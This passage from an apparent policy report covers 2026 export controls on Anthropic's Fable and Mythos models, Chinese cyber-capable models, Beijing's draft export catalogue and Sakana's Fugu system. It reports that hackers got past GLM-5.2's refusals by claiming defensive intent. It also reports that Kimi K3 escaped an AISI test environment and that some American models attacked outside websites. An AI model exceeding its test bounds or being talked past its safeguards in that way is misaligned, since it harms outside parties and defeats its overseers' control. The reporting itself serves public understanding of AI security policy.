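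This first step restored access to Mythos 5, although it was the more dangerous model, and left the restrictions on Fable in place. Mythos 5 went to a short list of organisations that the government could check, whereas Fable had been on sale to the public and depended on its safeguards to prevent misuse.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a short list of partners approved by the government. The White House had asked it to limit the release because of the model's capabilities. OpenAI agreed and said it had shared its partners' names with the government. It called the arrangement a "short-term step" and the best route to wider availability within weeks, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). OpenAI also said this kind of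 government process shouldn't become "the long-term default". By August the public could use GPT-5.6 Sol.

The request to OpenAI weakens the theory that the administration only wanted to punish Anthropic. But OpenAI only had to delay a launch, while Anthropic, under threat of prosecution, had to withdraw a product that people were already using.

OpenAI's consent was legally voluntary, but it came two weeks after the government had shown that it could use compulsion. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. S&P Global reported that Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread and that developers were now aware of it. R Street argues that the June order amounted to the compulsory approval that the executive order had disclaimed, with even less process, and Kessler's answer gives that argument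 considerable support.

### What Anthropic promised in return

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that his letter cited three commitments: Anthropic would look for security risks and report them, work with the government on its releases of current and future models, and disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce can bring the requirement back if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

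In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards and staff to help test them. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, share its reports on malicious users before publishing them, and provide teams and computing power for joint research. It said it would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

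Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic began drafting a common scale for how severe jailbreaks are, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. A shared scale might have given the company and the government a better basis for their discussion on 12 June.

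None of the published commitments bars foreigners from using Fable. People around the world could use it again from 1 July, and Anthropic hadn't announced any nationality check. The settlement changed what Fable would refuse to do and how much the government would know about later models. These terms fit Sacks's account, in which export control was a last resort after Anthropic refused to withdraw the model voluntarily. The order seems to have served mainly to pressure the company, and its wording about foreigners came from the law that Commerce used.

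Mythos 5 was slower to return for users abroad. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored it only for a set of US organisations and was still working with the government on access for Glasswing's other partners, including the international ones.

### How a private letter can require a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce control the export of civilian products that also have military uses. BIS does this through the Export Administration Regulations. It usually changes these rules in public, but it can also send a company a private "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without prior public comment.

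BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters dealt with particular customers, whereas the Anthropic letter covered every foreigner. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said BIS doesn't need them to sign off on these letters, and he confirmed that they hadn't reviewed the Anthropic letter.

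One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice procedure that goes with that section or, if not, on what basis it claimed it could skip those steps.

The other is a regulation on military intelligence, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give that concern a factual basis, but it calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. Such a requirement also shuts out users with no obvious link to Chinese or Russian intelligence services, such as a hospital in Canada.

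The order applied to people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil, the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa opens her employer's controlled design files in San Francisco, the law treats the employer as having exported them to India. The rule doesn't apply to citizens or permanent residents.

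AI companies employ many such engineers. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because of the rule's effect on American business. Rozenshtein also objects that the rule could bar some of the researchers needed to fix whatever the government is worried about.

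### Is using a hosted model an export?

The engineer in this example can read the files, but a customer of Fable types a request and gets an answer while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Lawyers disagree about whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreign customer.

Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the actual technology. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees and would not stop someone abroad from misusing Fable.

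Another argument is that the model's answers could count as technology, which export law defines as information needed to develop or use controlled items. Some of those items are tools for cyber attacks, so an answer that helps someone build one could qualify. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, replies that Lutnick's letter was about the models rather than particular answers, most of which didn't exist yet, and that it never identified the controlled items those answers would help to build.

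Commerce could also argue that giving a foreign laboratory access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because the laboratory could use that access to distill the model. Anthropic has often warned that companies such as DeepSeek do this, so it would be awkward for Anthropic to dismiss the argument.

The Harvard essay still argues that this reasoning is weak. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct something like the original source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable a release.

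BIS's own advisory opinions are another problem for the department. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that using software over the internet isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use, but the bill was still pending in Congress at the end of June. It would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

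On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible" but doubted that remote use is an export. The Harvard essay, which discusses the letter's text, calls the legal backing novel and uncertain. The order's legal basis was stronger for foreign employees who handle the weights than for customers, even though customers were the reason for issuing it.

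Commerce has other options, but none is straightforward. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but under a different statute, which protects the free flow of "informational materials". Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features of a model that cause concern and publish a control on them in a category it keeps for newly restricted items. All developers would then know the threshold in advance, but Commerce would still have to show that remote use is an export.

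Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, and the court might have answered the question. But the Commerce Department lifted the order a week later, which removed the immediate reason for a ruling and left the department free to send another letter.

### Did the order help foreign rivals?

Critics argued that customers who lost Fable would turn to foreign models, especially Chinese ones, and that foreign governments and companies would become less willing to depend on American AI.

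To show that customers switched because of the order, we would need usage figures from before and after it. The figures people cited at the time were from too early. Sureka, writing for the financial site Traders Union, reports that on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, four of the five most popular models in the first two weeks of June were Chinese. Among its 20 most-used models, the Chinese ones processed twice as many tokens as the American ones. Anthropic switched Fable off on the evening of June 12, so nearly all of this usage came before the order and shows that Chinese models were already popular there.

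Price helps to explain why, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5, according to Gordon (2026) in Fortune. Later usage figures would also be hard to interpret. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, so a rise in the use of Chinese models that month could simply mean that people were trying a good new model.

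The order may also have had only a small effect. It covered two models that had been out for three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on them. Customers could use Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 instead, which are both American. By July, 360 had announced Tulongfeng and Sakana AI had announced Fugu Ultra, but these came within weeks of the order, so they were probably already in development.

The order probably did little to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries either. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026) reports that Bruce Schneier expected other leading models to be no more than a few months behind Mythos and open ones less than a year behind. If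 he was right, even a permanent ban would have delayed adversaries by only months. Such a delay can help defenders fix flaws, but this order also took Mythos away from them.

The argument about trust is stronger. R Street calls the order an effective advertisement for countries to build their own AI or find other partners, because it showed that Washington could cut off an American model without warning or a public explanation. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and says it undercuts global safety and governance. Both are predictions about decisions that governments and companies make over years, so usage figures from June couldn't confirm or refute them. A foreign bank or ministry would probably now want a second supplier, even though the shutdown was short.

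A Chinese supplier may not be much safer in this respect. Within weeks of the order, Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* described reports that China's commerce ministry had met technology companies to discuss restricting exports of their best models. Open weights offer more protection. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A customer who keeps a copy and has the hardware to run it can therefore keep using the model whatever either government decides.

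## What have Chinese developers built, and how close are they to the state?

Chinese companies have produced two kinds of cyber-capable system. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish general-purpose models that turned out to be good at security work, and anyone can download them. 360 Security Technology, a cybersecurity company also known as Qihoo 360, has announced two tools built for finding flaws and defending networks, but outsiders haven't been able to check its claims about them. The Chinese state has invested in at least one of these companies, works with another and has legal power over all of them. There is much less public evidence that it directs what they build or uses the flaws their models find.

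### General models that are good at security work

| Model | Developer | Date in 2026 | How the developer released it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April | Weights public |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June | Weights public, MIT licence |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July | Weights public from 27 July |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August | Weights public after security reviews |
| Hy4 | Tencent | November | Offensive cyber functions reduced |
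| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | By November | Offensive cyber functions reduced |
| Latest flagship Qwen | Alibaba | By November | Weights withheld |

GLM-5.2 made the biggest impression on security researchers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that Graphistry, a security firm, called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend to people who want something close to the best closed models. Z.ai had published no cyber test results and promoted GLM-5.2 for long programming jobs. The model's security skill seems to have come with its programming skill, as Anthropic says happened with Mythos Preview.

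Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's programming ability generously, placing it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI ran its own software test, with tasks the model couldn't have seen in training, and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

GLM-5.2 is trained to refuse some requests, but whether it does depends heavily on how the user words them. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them. When CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks, it never refused, although each task could run to 300 turns. The model would probably refuse a user who said he was robbing a web shop, but help him if he asked only for a working exploit. Axios reports that hackers on Russian-language forums got past the refusals by telling the model that they wanted to protect their own company.

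Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times that of GLM-5.2. At one byte per parameter, K3 wouldn't fit on the eight-chip server that runs GLM-5.2, so fewer people can run it themselves. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later, along with a technical report and the main software it used for training. Developers may download, run and adapt K3 for internal research or to build products for end users. These terms are narrower than the MIT licence, which also lets a cloud company sell access to the bare model.

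Ding and Anderson report that K3 also escaped from a test environment at AISI. Researchers said the test showed that K3 lacked cybersecurity controls, though unlike some American models in the summer, it didn't go on to attack other companies' websites.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the oldest of the three main models and the weakest on the only cyber test where CAISI gives figures for both it and GLM-5.2. It has fewer than two trillion parameters. Real attacks don't necessarily require the strongest model, though, and CrowdStrike's October finding about attacks in 14 countries concerned a DeepSeek model.

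### 360's two security tools

Zhou Hongyi, who founded 360, presented Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen at a cybersecurity conference in Beijing on 24 June. Tulongfeng searches for vulnerabilities and Yitianzhen automates defence. According to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, the names probably come from a classic martial-arts novel in which two weapons make their owners supreme.

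Zhou said that leading Chinese models were weaker than the best Western ones, and that 360 made up for this by combining models with agents, its own security expertise and automated tools. 360 doesn't claim to have trained a model as strong as Mythos. The Decoder only outlines the method, but the earlier web-shop example shows how such a system could work. Specialists who have seen hundreds of missing permission checks write down where such checks usually belong. One agent uses those notes to search the shop's code for suspicious pages. An ordinary program then logs in as each of two customers and requests the other's invoice, and another agent discards the false alarms. The model only has to make a series of fairly small judgments, so it can be weaker than one that does the whole job from a single prompt.

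This approach is sensible because results depend so much on the harness that a company with good tools and long experience could get a lot out of a second-rate model. It works best for flaws that follow a known pattern. A written procedure helps less with memory flaws that need an unusual exploit, such as the Apache Arrow flaw that Codex attacked.

Zhou said that Tulongfeng had already flagged 3,432 vulnerabilities. He may be right, but the number means little unless we know how many of those flaws have been confirmed, how severe they are, and whether anyone had already reported them. If 360's total includes everything the tool reported, as the largest figure on Anthropic's dashboard does, it could shrink a great deal under review.

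Zhou also estimated that Chinese models were 20 to 30 percent behind the best Western ones, but the size of the gap depends on the test. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 nearly matched Mythos Preview on graduate-level science questions, scoring 91.4% to its 92.9%. On building exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%, a larger gap than Zhou's estimate. The exploit test is much closer to what Tulongfeng is supposed to compete on.

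Outsiders have verified very little. The Decoder notes that nobody can confirm Zhou's claims without independent tests, and Ofonagoro (2026), in *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos*, adds that it is unclear whether anyone outside China can access the tools. 360 could let outsiders check some of the claims without giving them access by listing flaws that software makers have since fixed and credited to it, as Anthropic now does.

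Zhou also had a commercial reason to describe a large threat and a Chinese answer to it. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports his complaint that American organisations could scan Chinese systems with Mythos while China was shut out of Glasswing, and his argument that China needed an equivalent as a deterrent. The complaint about Glasswing is reasonable whether or not his product works.

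### Investors and the Entity List

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI. Tsinghua is a public university, so the company grew out of state-funded research, as many American technology companies did. State-owned investors from the cities of Hangzhou and Zhuhai put money into it in 2025. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. By July the company was worth about $65 billion, according to CAISI, though its 2025 revenue was only $105 million.

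A city government that owns part of a company has a financial interest in it and probably has easy access to its managers. This doesn't show that Beijing decides what Z.ai trains or publishes. Chinese cities invest in many local start-ups, often for the jobs and tax revenue. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, written in April, contrasts the central state's very limited support for AI laboratories with the hundreds of billions it has invested in chip hardware.

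DeepSeek has a different background, having grown out of High-Flyer, a private hedge fund. Moonshot is a start-up that counts Alibaba among its investors.

The US government has put both 360 and Zhipu on the Entity List. The Commerce Department announced the listing of 360 and 23 other organisations in 2020, citing a significant risk that they would support the purchase of items for military use in China. It added Zhipu in January 2025, saying the company advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

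The listings show that a committee of several American departments considered each company a risk to national security. The published reasons are too general to show more. They don't identify a contract, a product or a military unit that used one, and the reason given for 360 is a risk rather than something the company had done. The committee may have had classified evidence, which outsiders can't assess. Both decisions came well before GLM-5.2 and Tulongfeng, so they can't be judgments about what these systems can do.

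### Military and security work

In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations. The official said the company's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the People's Liberation Army and organisations tied to the defence industry. Reuters couldn't verify the records independently.

Even if the count is right, it measures mentions of DeepSeek in procurement notices, not contracts with the company. A military institute can download DeepSeek's model like anyone else and pay a local contractor to install it. The procurement notice would mention DeepSeek, but the company might never learn of the work. The official also said that DeepSeek had provided services to military research institutions. That would be a direct link, but the number of mentions is not evidence of those services.

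360 worked openly with a government body, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, to investigate a break-in at Northwestern Polytechnical University in 2022. They blamed the NSA. The university does a lot of military research, so the authorities evidently trusted 360 with sensitive work. But that work was defensive, and it doesn't show that 360 gives the state vulnerabilities to use in attacks.

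American developers also have close ties to their government. Anthropic, for example, has engineers inside the NSA. A Chinese company's work with its government is therefore weak evidence of anything unusual. The more important difference is what each government can legally demand, and Chinese law imposes extensive requirements concerning vulnerabilities.

### The rule on reporting flaws within 48 hours

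Since 1 September 2021, companies that supply network products in China, including software, have had to report vulnerabilities in those products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. The ministry issued the regulations with the cyberspace regulator and the Ministry of Public Security. The industry ministry passes the reports to the national computer emergency team and to a centre that alerts other authorities to threats.

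A company usually needs much longer than two days to write and test a patch. In the meantime, officials know about a flaw that can still be exploited on every customer's machine. They can use that knowledge to warn hospitals and power companies, or pass it to hackers who work for the state.

The deadline applies to the product's supplier, whoever found the flaw. If Tulongfeng found the missing invoice check in a Chinese company's software and 360 told the company, the company would have two days to tell the ministry. If the flaw were in a program by an American company with no business in China, nobody would have a deadline for reporting it to the ministry. However, the regulations encourage people who find flaws to report them to government databases, including one run by a body that belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. They also forbid giving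 unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's supplier.

The ministry seems to expect more than the text requires. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a component of a great many Java programs, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the code. The ministry heard about it later and suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. After that, a Chinese security company would be taking a risk by reporting a flaw only to the product's foreign maker.

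It is harder to show that flaws reported under the rule end up in attacks. Microsoft argued in 2022 that the growing use of zero-days by Chinese state hackers probably reflected the rule's first full year. This is plausible, but the argument rests mainly on timing. Proving it would require tracing a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack that used it before it was patched, and Chinese government employees are best placed to do that.

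AI makes the rule more important, because when a tool finds thousands of flaws in Chinese products, the ministry will receive thousands of reports before the patches are ready. The rule matters less to foreigners who use Chinese models. Foreign testers who run GLM-5.2 on their own servers send nothing to China when it finds a flaw, though they are trusting Z.ai with their code if they use its hosted service instead.

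The ban on sharing unpublished details with foreigners also gives 360 a legitimate reason not to show them flaws that haven't been patched, but it does little to justify silence about those that have.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Chinese laboratories were behind when they started to publish their best models, and openness got people to try them anyway. ChinaTalk argues that it won them trust, worldwide adoption and brand recognition, but reduced their revenue. A foreign bank that doesn't trust a Chinese company with its data can run the model on its own machines. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 persuaded much of the Chinese industry to copy its approach. Some of the people involved also believe in open research.

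Published weights are also easy to export. A company under American restrictions may find it hard to build data centres around the world, but it can put the weights online and leave users to supply the chips. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* adds that publishing weights has encouraged innovation within China and given Beijing a source of influence over countries that build on Chinese models.

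The government came to like the results. In July Xinhua, the state news agency, praised open weights as a way to give poorer countries access to advanced AI, and accused Western companies of creating an oligopoly. It reported that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on Hugging Face. At about the same time, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

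This is mostly official approval of something companies were already doing for their own reasons. In April the companies seemed to be moving away from open releases. ChinaTalk reported that Alibaba had released two new Qwen models only as hosted services and that Z.ai was keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed, because the companies needed money. They can't spend tens of billions on training as their American competitors do, and it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download for free. The government had praised open source but hadn't funded it.

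DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing weights after April, which suggests that Alibaba was following its own business strategy. A closed release from Alibaba is therefore not by itself a sign of pressure from Beijing.

### Has Beijing begun to hold models back?

The first good evidence of government interest in limits came in July. Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the options went as far as barring public release. Transpacifica's newsletter article *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* cautioned that the limits might apply only to future models and might never come into force, and that China already had the power to restrict open releases but hadn't used it.

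Nine days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Openness was the first of four views on AI he set out, and the second was about being aware of risks and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, therefore gives a better reading of the speech than Homeland Security News Wire, which describes it as support without conditions. Webster concluded in August that Beijing wanted both openness and control and hadn't decided how to balance them.

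On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, according to the official announcement carried in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment on the draft.

Two of the AI entries directly concern cyber capabilities. China would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and would require a licence to export technology that uses AI to help find vulnerabilities, according to Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The technology requiring a licence sounds like Tulongfeng, so 360 would probably need permission to transfer its technology to a foreign customer. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export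 controls* (2026) reports another proposed ban, on AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence and core government work.

A separate entry would require a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of the largest or best general models. ChinaTalk reads it as covering any model that meets at least one of three conditions.

- The developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (individual calculations) to train it. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this, and the largest are at about a fifth of it.
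- It has at least two trillion parameters. In October only four recent Chinese models did, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max.
- It is among the top ten in the world, which could mean for performance, safety, training efficiency or amount of use, and the draft names no ranking body.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the entry more narrowly, reporting that the restriction on models of two trillion parameters applies to those trained on "important data", which China's cyberspace regulator defines as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. If the condition is real and officials apply it strictly, a model as big as Kimi K3 could fall outside the entry if it was trained without such data.

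Exceptions make the draft less severe than it looks. Technology that is already public is exempt, so the controls would not apply to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. New open-source releases would get an automatic licence, which Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* describes as letting an export go ahead once the company has registered it. Beijing would know about each release in advance and would normally allow it.

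The ministry also addressed hosted models, the question that divided American lawyers in June. According to its full answers in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a company doesn't export a restricted model by letting foreigners use it through a programming interface, an app or an online service. Installing the model abroad is an export, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence. The US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic was much broader, covering foreign users who never received the weights. China's version makes more sense as a way to protect technology, but it doesn't stop foreign hackers from misusing hosted models, which they can do without the weights.

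The most difficult case is a general model that can also write malicious code. If the ban covers it, no licence is available, not even an automatic one. If the ban covers only specialised tools, an open-weight model with the same abilities could be released after registration. The ministry's answers don't cover this case. A cautious company would want its model clearly outside the ban, and the simplest way to achieve that is to make the model worse at cyberattacks.

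Tencent and Moonshot have done roughly this. Ding and Anderson report that Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out with weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material from the training data makes misuse harder at a reasonable cost but isn't perfect. One advantage over refusals is that a user can't unlock knowledge the model never learned.

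Tencent released Hy4 within weeks of the draft, but the timing doesn't prove that the draft caused the change. A few weeks is very little time to rebuild a large model's training data, so the company either started earlier or made the change late in training. It may also have had other reasons. Yao Shunyu, its chief AI scientist, said in November that models were reaching the point where they could do real harm, and any company that sells abroad would want to avoid being linked to hacking.

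The Chinese government began collecting information before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even if the export had already begun. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions. It also noticed that the form has a question about exports without a contract, which may be aimed at open releases. According to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a social media account belonging to the state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and had completed open releases and overseas licensing. The process took at most six days, which suggests that registration wasn't much of an obstacle for companies the government was happy to use as examples. Officials might treat a model with Mythos-level abilities differently.

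The state can be tougher when it wants to be. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. The registration rule now also covers such changes of ownership.

Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't cutting off its open models but wants it known that it could. This fits the evidence from October and November fairly well. It means the labs' freedom to publish now depends on officials continuing to approve. That dependence ties the labs to the state much more closely than any of the known investments do, and it applies to all of them, including those without a state investor.

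### Has a Chinese Mythos appeared?

Jie Tang, the Tsinghua professor who founded Z.ai, estimated in June that a Mythos-class Chinese model would arrive before the first quarter of 2027, The Decoder reported. He also said publicly that Z.ai would probably have an open model to rival Claude Fable before the end of 2026, according to Axios. These are nearly the same forecast, because Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with Anthropic's screening added. Someone who downloaded an open model as good as Fable could run it without that screening.

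By early December Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, and Moonshot had released two versions of Kimi K3. When its weights came out, K3 was third in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking of overall ability, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the CyberBinGym tests, however, K3 found most of the flaws but exploited none of the programs. Mythos Preview wasn't tested on CyberBinGym, but it was well known from the start for turning flaws into working exploits, so it is hard to call K3 its equal.

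Tang's deadline is still a few weeks away, and his estimate was reasonable given Epoch AI's figure for the lag. But the forecast has become harder to check. If Chinese companies deliberately weaken the offensive skills of the models they release, a poor score at writing exploits could mean either that they can't build a Chinese Mythos or that they have decided not to publish one. The model they have to match has also kept improving, and Anthropic had reached Mythos 5.2 by November.

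## What can Japan build for itself, and what does it still borrow?

Japan can build software that coordinates AI models and adapt foreign models to its needs, but it still borrows the strongest models, mostly from the United States. The main Japanese developer in this field is Sakana AI, a Tokyo company founded in 2023 by Llion Jones, formerly of Google, and David Ha, formerly of Stability AI. NTT, NEC, SoftBank and Preferred Networks have also trained language models, but none of the four appears to have released one for finding or exploiting software flaws.

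Sakana AI has worked on ways to combine existing models rather than compete on size, a choice it made early on. SpaceDaily reported that Ha told AFP in 2025 that a new company building a gigantic model had a low chance of success, "especially in Japan", where the resources to run energy-intensive data centres are scarce.

### How Fugu divides up a task

Sakana AI released two versions of its system, Fugu and Fugu Ultra, on 22 June 2026. Customers use it like a single model, sending a request and getting one answer back. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) names Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models the system uses. All three are American and closed. The report doesn't list the other models.

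The basic version, Fugu, is a language model that scores every model in the pool and forwards each request to the one it selects, instead of writing a reply itself. This adds little delay, and in a long job Fugu can choose again at every turn.

To train Fugu, Sakana ran each model in the pool several times on questions with known answers and averaged its scores. It then converted the averages into target shares with a softmax formula, in which a model's share is exp(r/τ) divided by the sum of exp(r/τ) for all the models. The model's average score is r, and τ controls how strongly the formula favours the best model. For example, if three models average 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and τ is 0.3, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. Fugu learned to reproduce these shares, so it also learned when the second-best model was nearly as good as the best.

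Short questions don't test how well a model handles a long programming job, which requires using tools and responding to errors. Sakana therefore made many slightly different copies of Fugu, ran them on whole jobs, and blended the most successful ones into the next version. It repeated this many times, scoring each job only as completed or not.

Fugu Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction in ordinary language, the number of the model that should carry it out, and a list of earlier results that this model may read. The output of the final step is the answer. During training, a plan scored zero if the software couldn't read it, half a point if it led to a wrong answer, and one point if the answer was right. Ultra learned from these scores which models to use for planning, coding and checking.

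Ultra uses a list of readable results because models tend to follow one another. In what Sakana calls "orchestration collapse", the first model to start work sets the direction and the later ones add little. Ultra keeps the models' work separate within a plan unless the list allows otherwise. The models share a memory from one plan to the next, so they don't have to repeat searches.

### An example: attacking a cipher

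Terminal Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, includes a security task that Sakana describes. The model has to write a program that recovers the secret key of a cipher similar to FEAL, which NTT designed in the 1980s. The program can choose messages and see the encrypted versions.

A standard method is to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. If the attacker knows how that difference should look partway through the cipher, he can try possible values for part of the key and discard any that don't produce that difference.

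Ultra first assigned Opus 4.8 to write the attack. It then told GPT-5.5, acting as a mathematics specialist, to derive the whole attack again from first principles and trace the cipher bit by bit. GPT-5.5 had to find the exact difference that the attack needed to recover part of the key.

Using a second model makes sense here because a program can look right and still contain a wrong constant. But cryptographers worked out how to attack FEAL decades ago, so this example is weak evidence that Fugu can find new flaws in a well-defended system.

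### Does Fugu match Fable and Mythos?

In its launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI describes Ultra as "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on engineering, science and reasoning tests, but the published scores are mixed.

| Test | Fugu Ultra | Best of the three named pool models | Anthropic's restricted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 73.7 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) | 80.3 (Fable 5) |
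| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 93.2 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.8 (Fable 5) |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 94.6 (Mythos Preview) |

Press reports correctly give Fugu Ultra's score as 73.7, while the basic Fugu scored only 59.0. Financial Express' *Japan’s Sakana Fugu is here to challenge Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* compared Ultra's score with 77.8 for "Mythos 5" and 80.3 for Fable 5. The 77.8 almost certainly belongs to Mythos Preview, the Mythos model in Sakana's own comparison. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, so there is no obvious reason for Mythos 5 to do worse at ordinary programming.

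Ultra was therefore 6.6 points behind Fable on software repairs, but it was ahead on programming problems. NDTV's *A Japanese AI System Reportedly Beat Claude 5 On Certain Benchmarks* reports that the science test has 198 questions, so Ultra's lead over Mythos Preview on that test is about two questions.

These comparisons are also rough. Sakana ran Fugu on SWE-Bench Pro with a minimal harness but took the other models' scores from their developers, who may have used better harnesses. The basic Fugu scored ten points lower than Opus 4.8, although it could have sent every request to Opus. Either it chose poorly among the models or the minimal harness lowered its score.

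None of the 11 tests in the June report is a dedicated cyber test, and a model that scores well in programming and science may still lag behind others in security. GLM-5.2, for example, came much closer to Mythos Preview in science than in building exploits.

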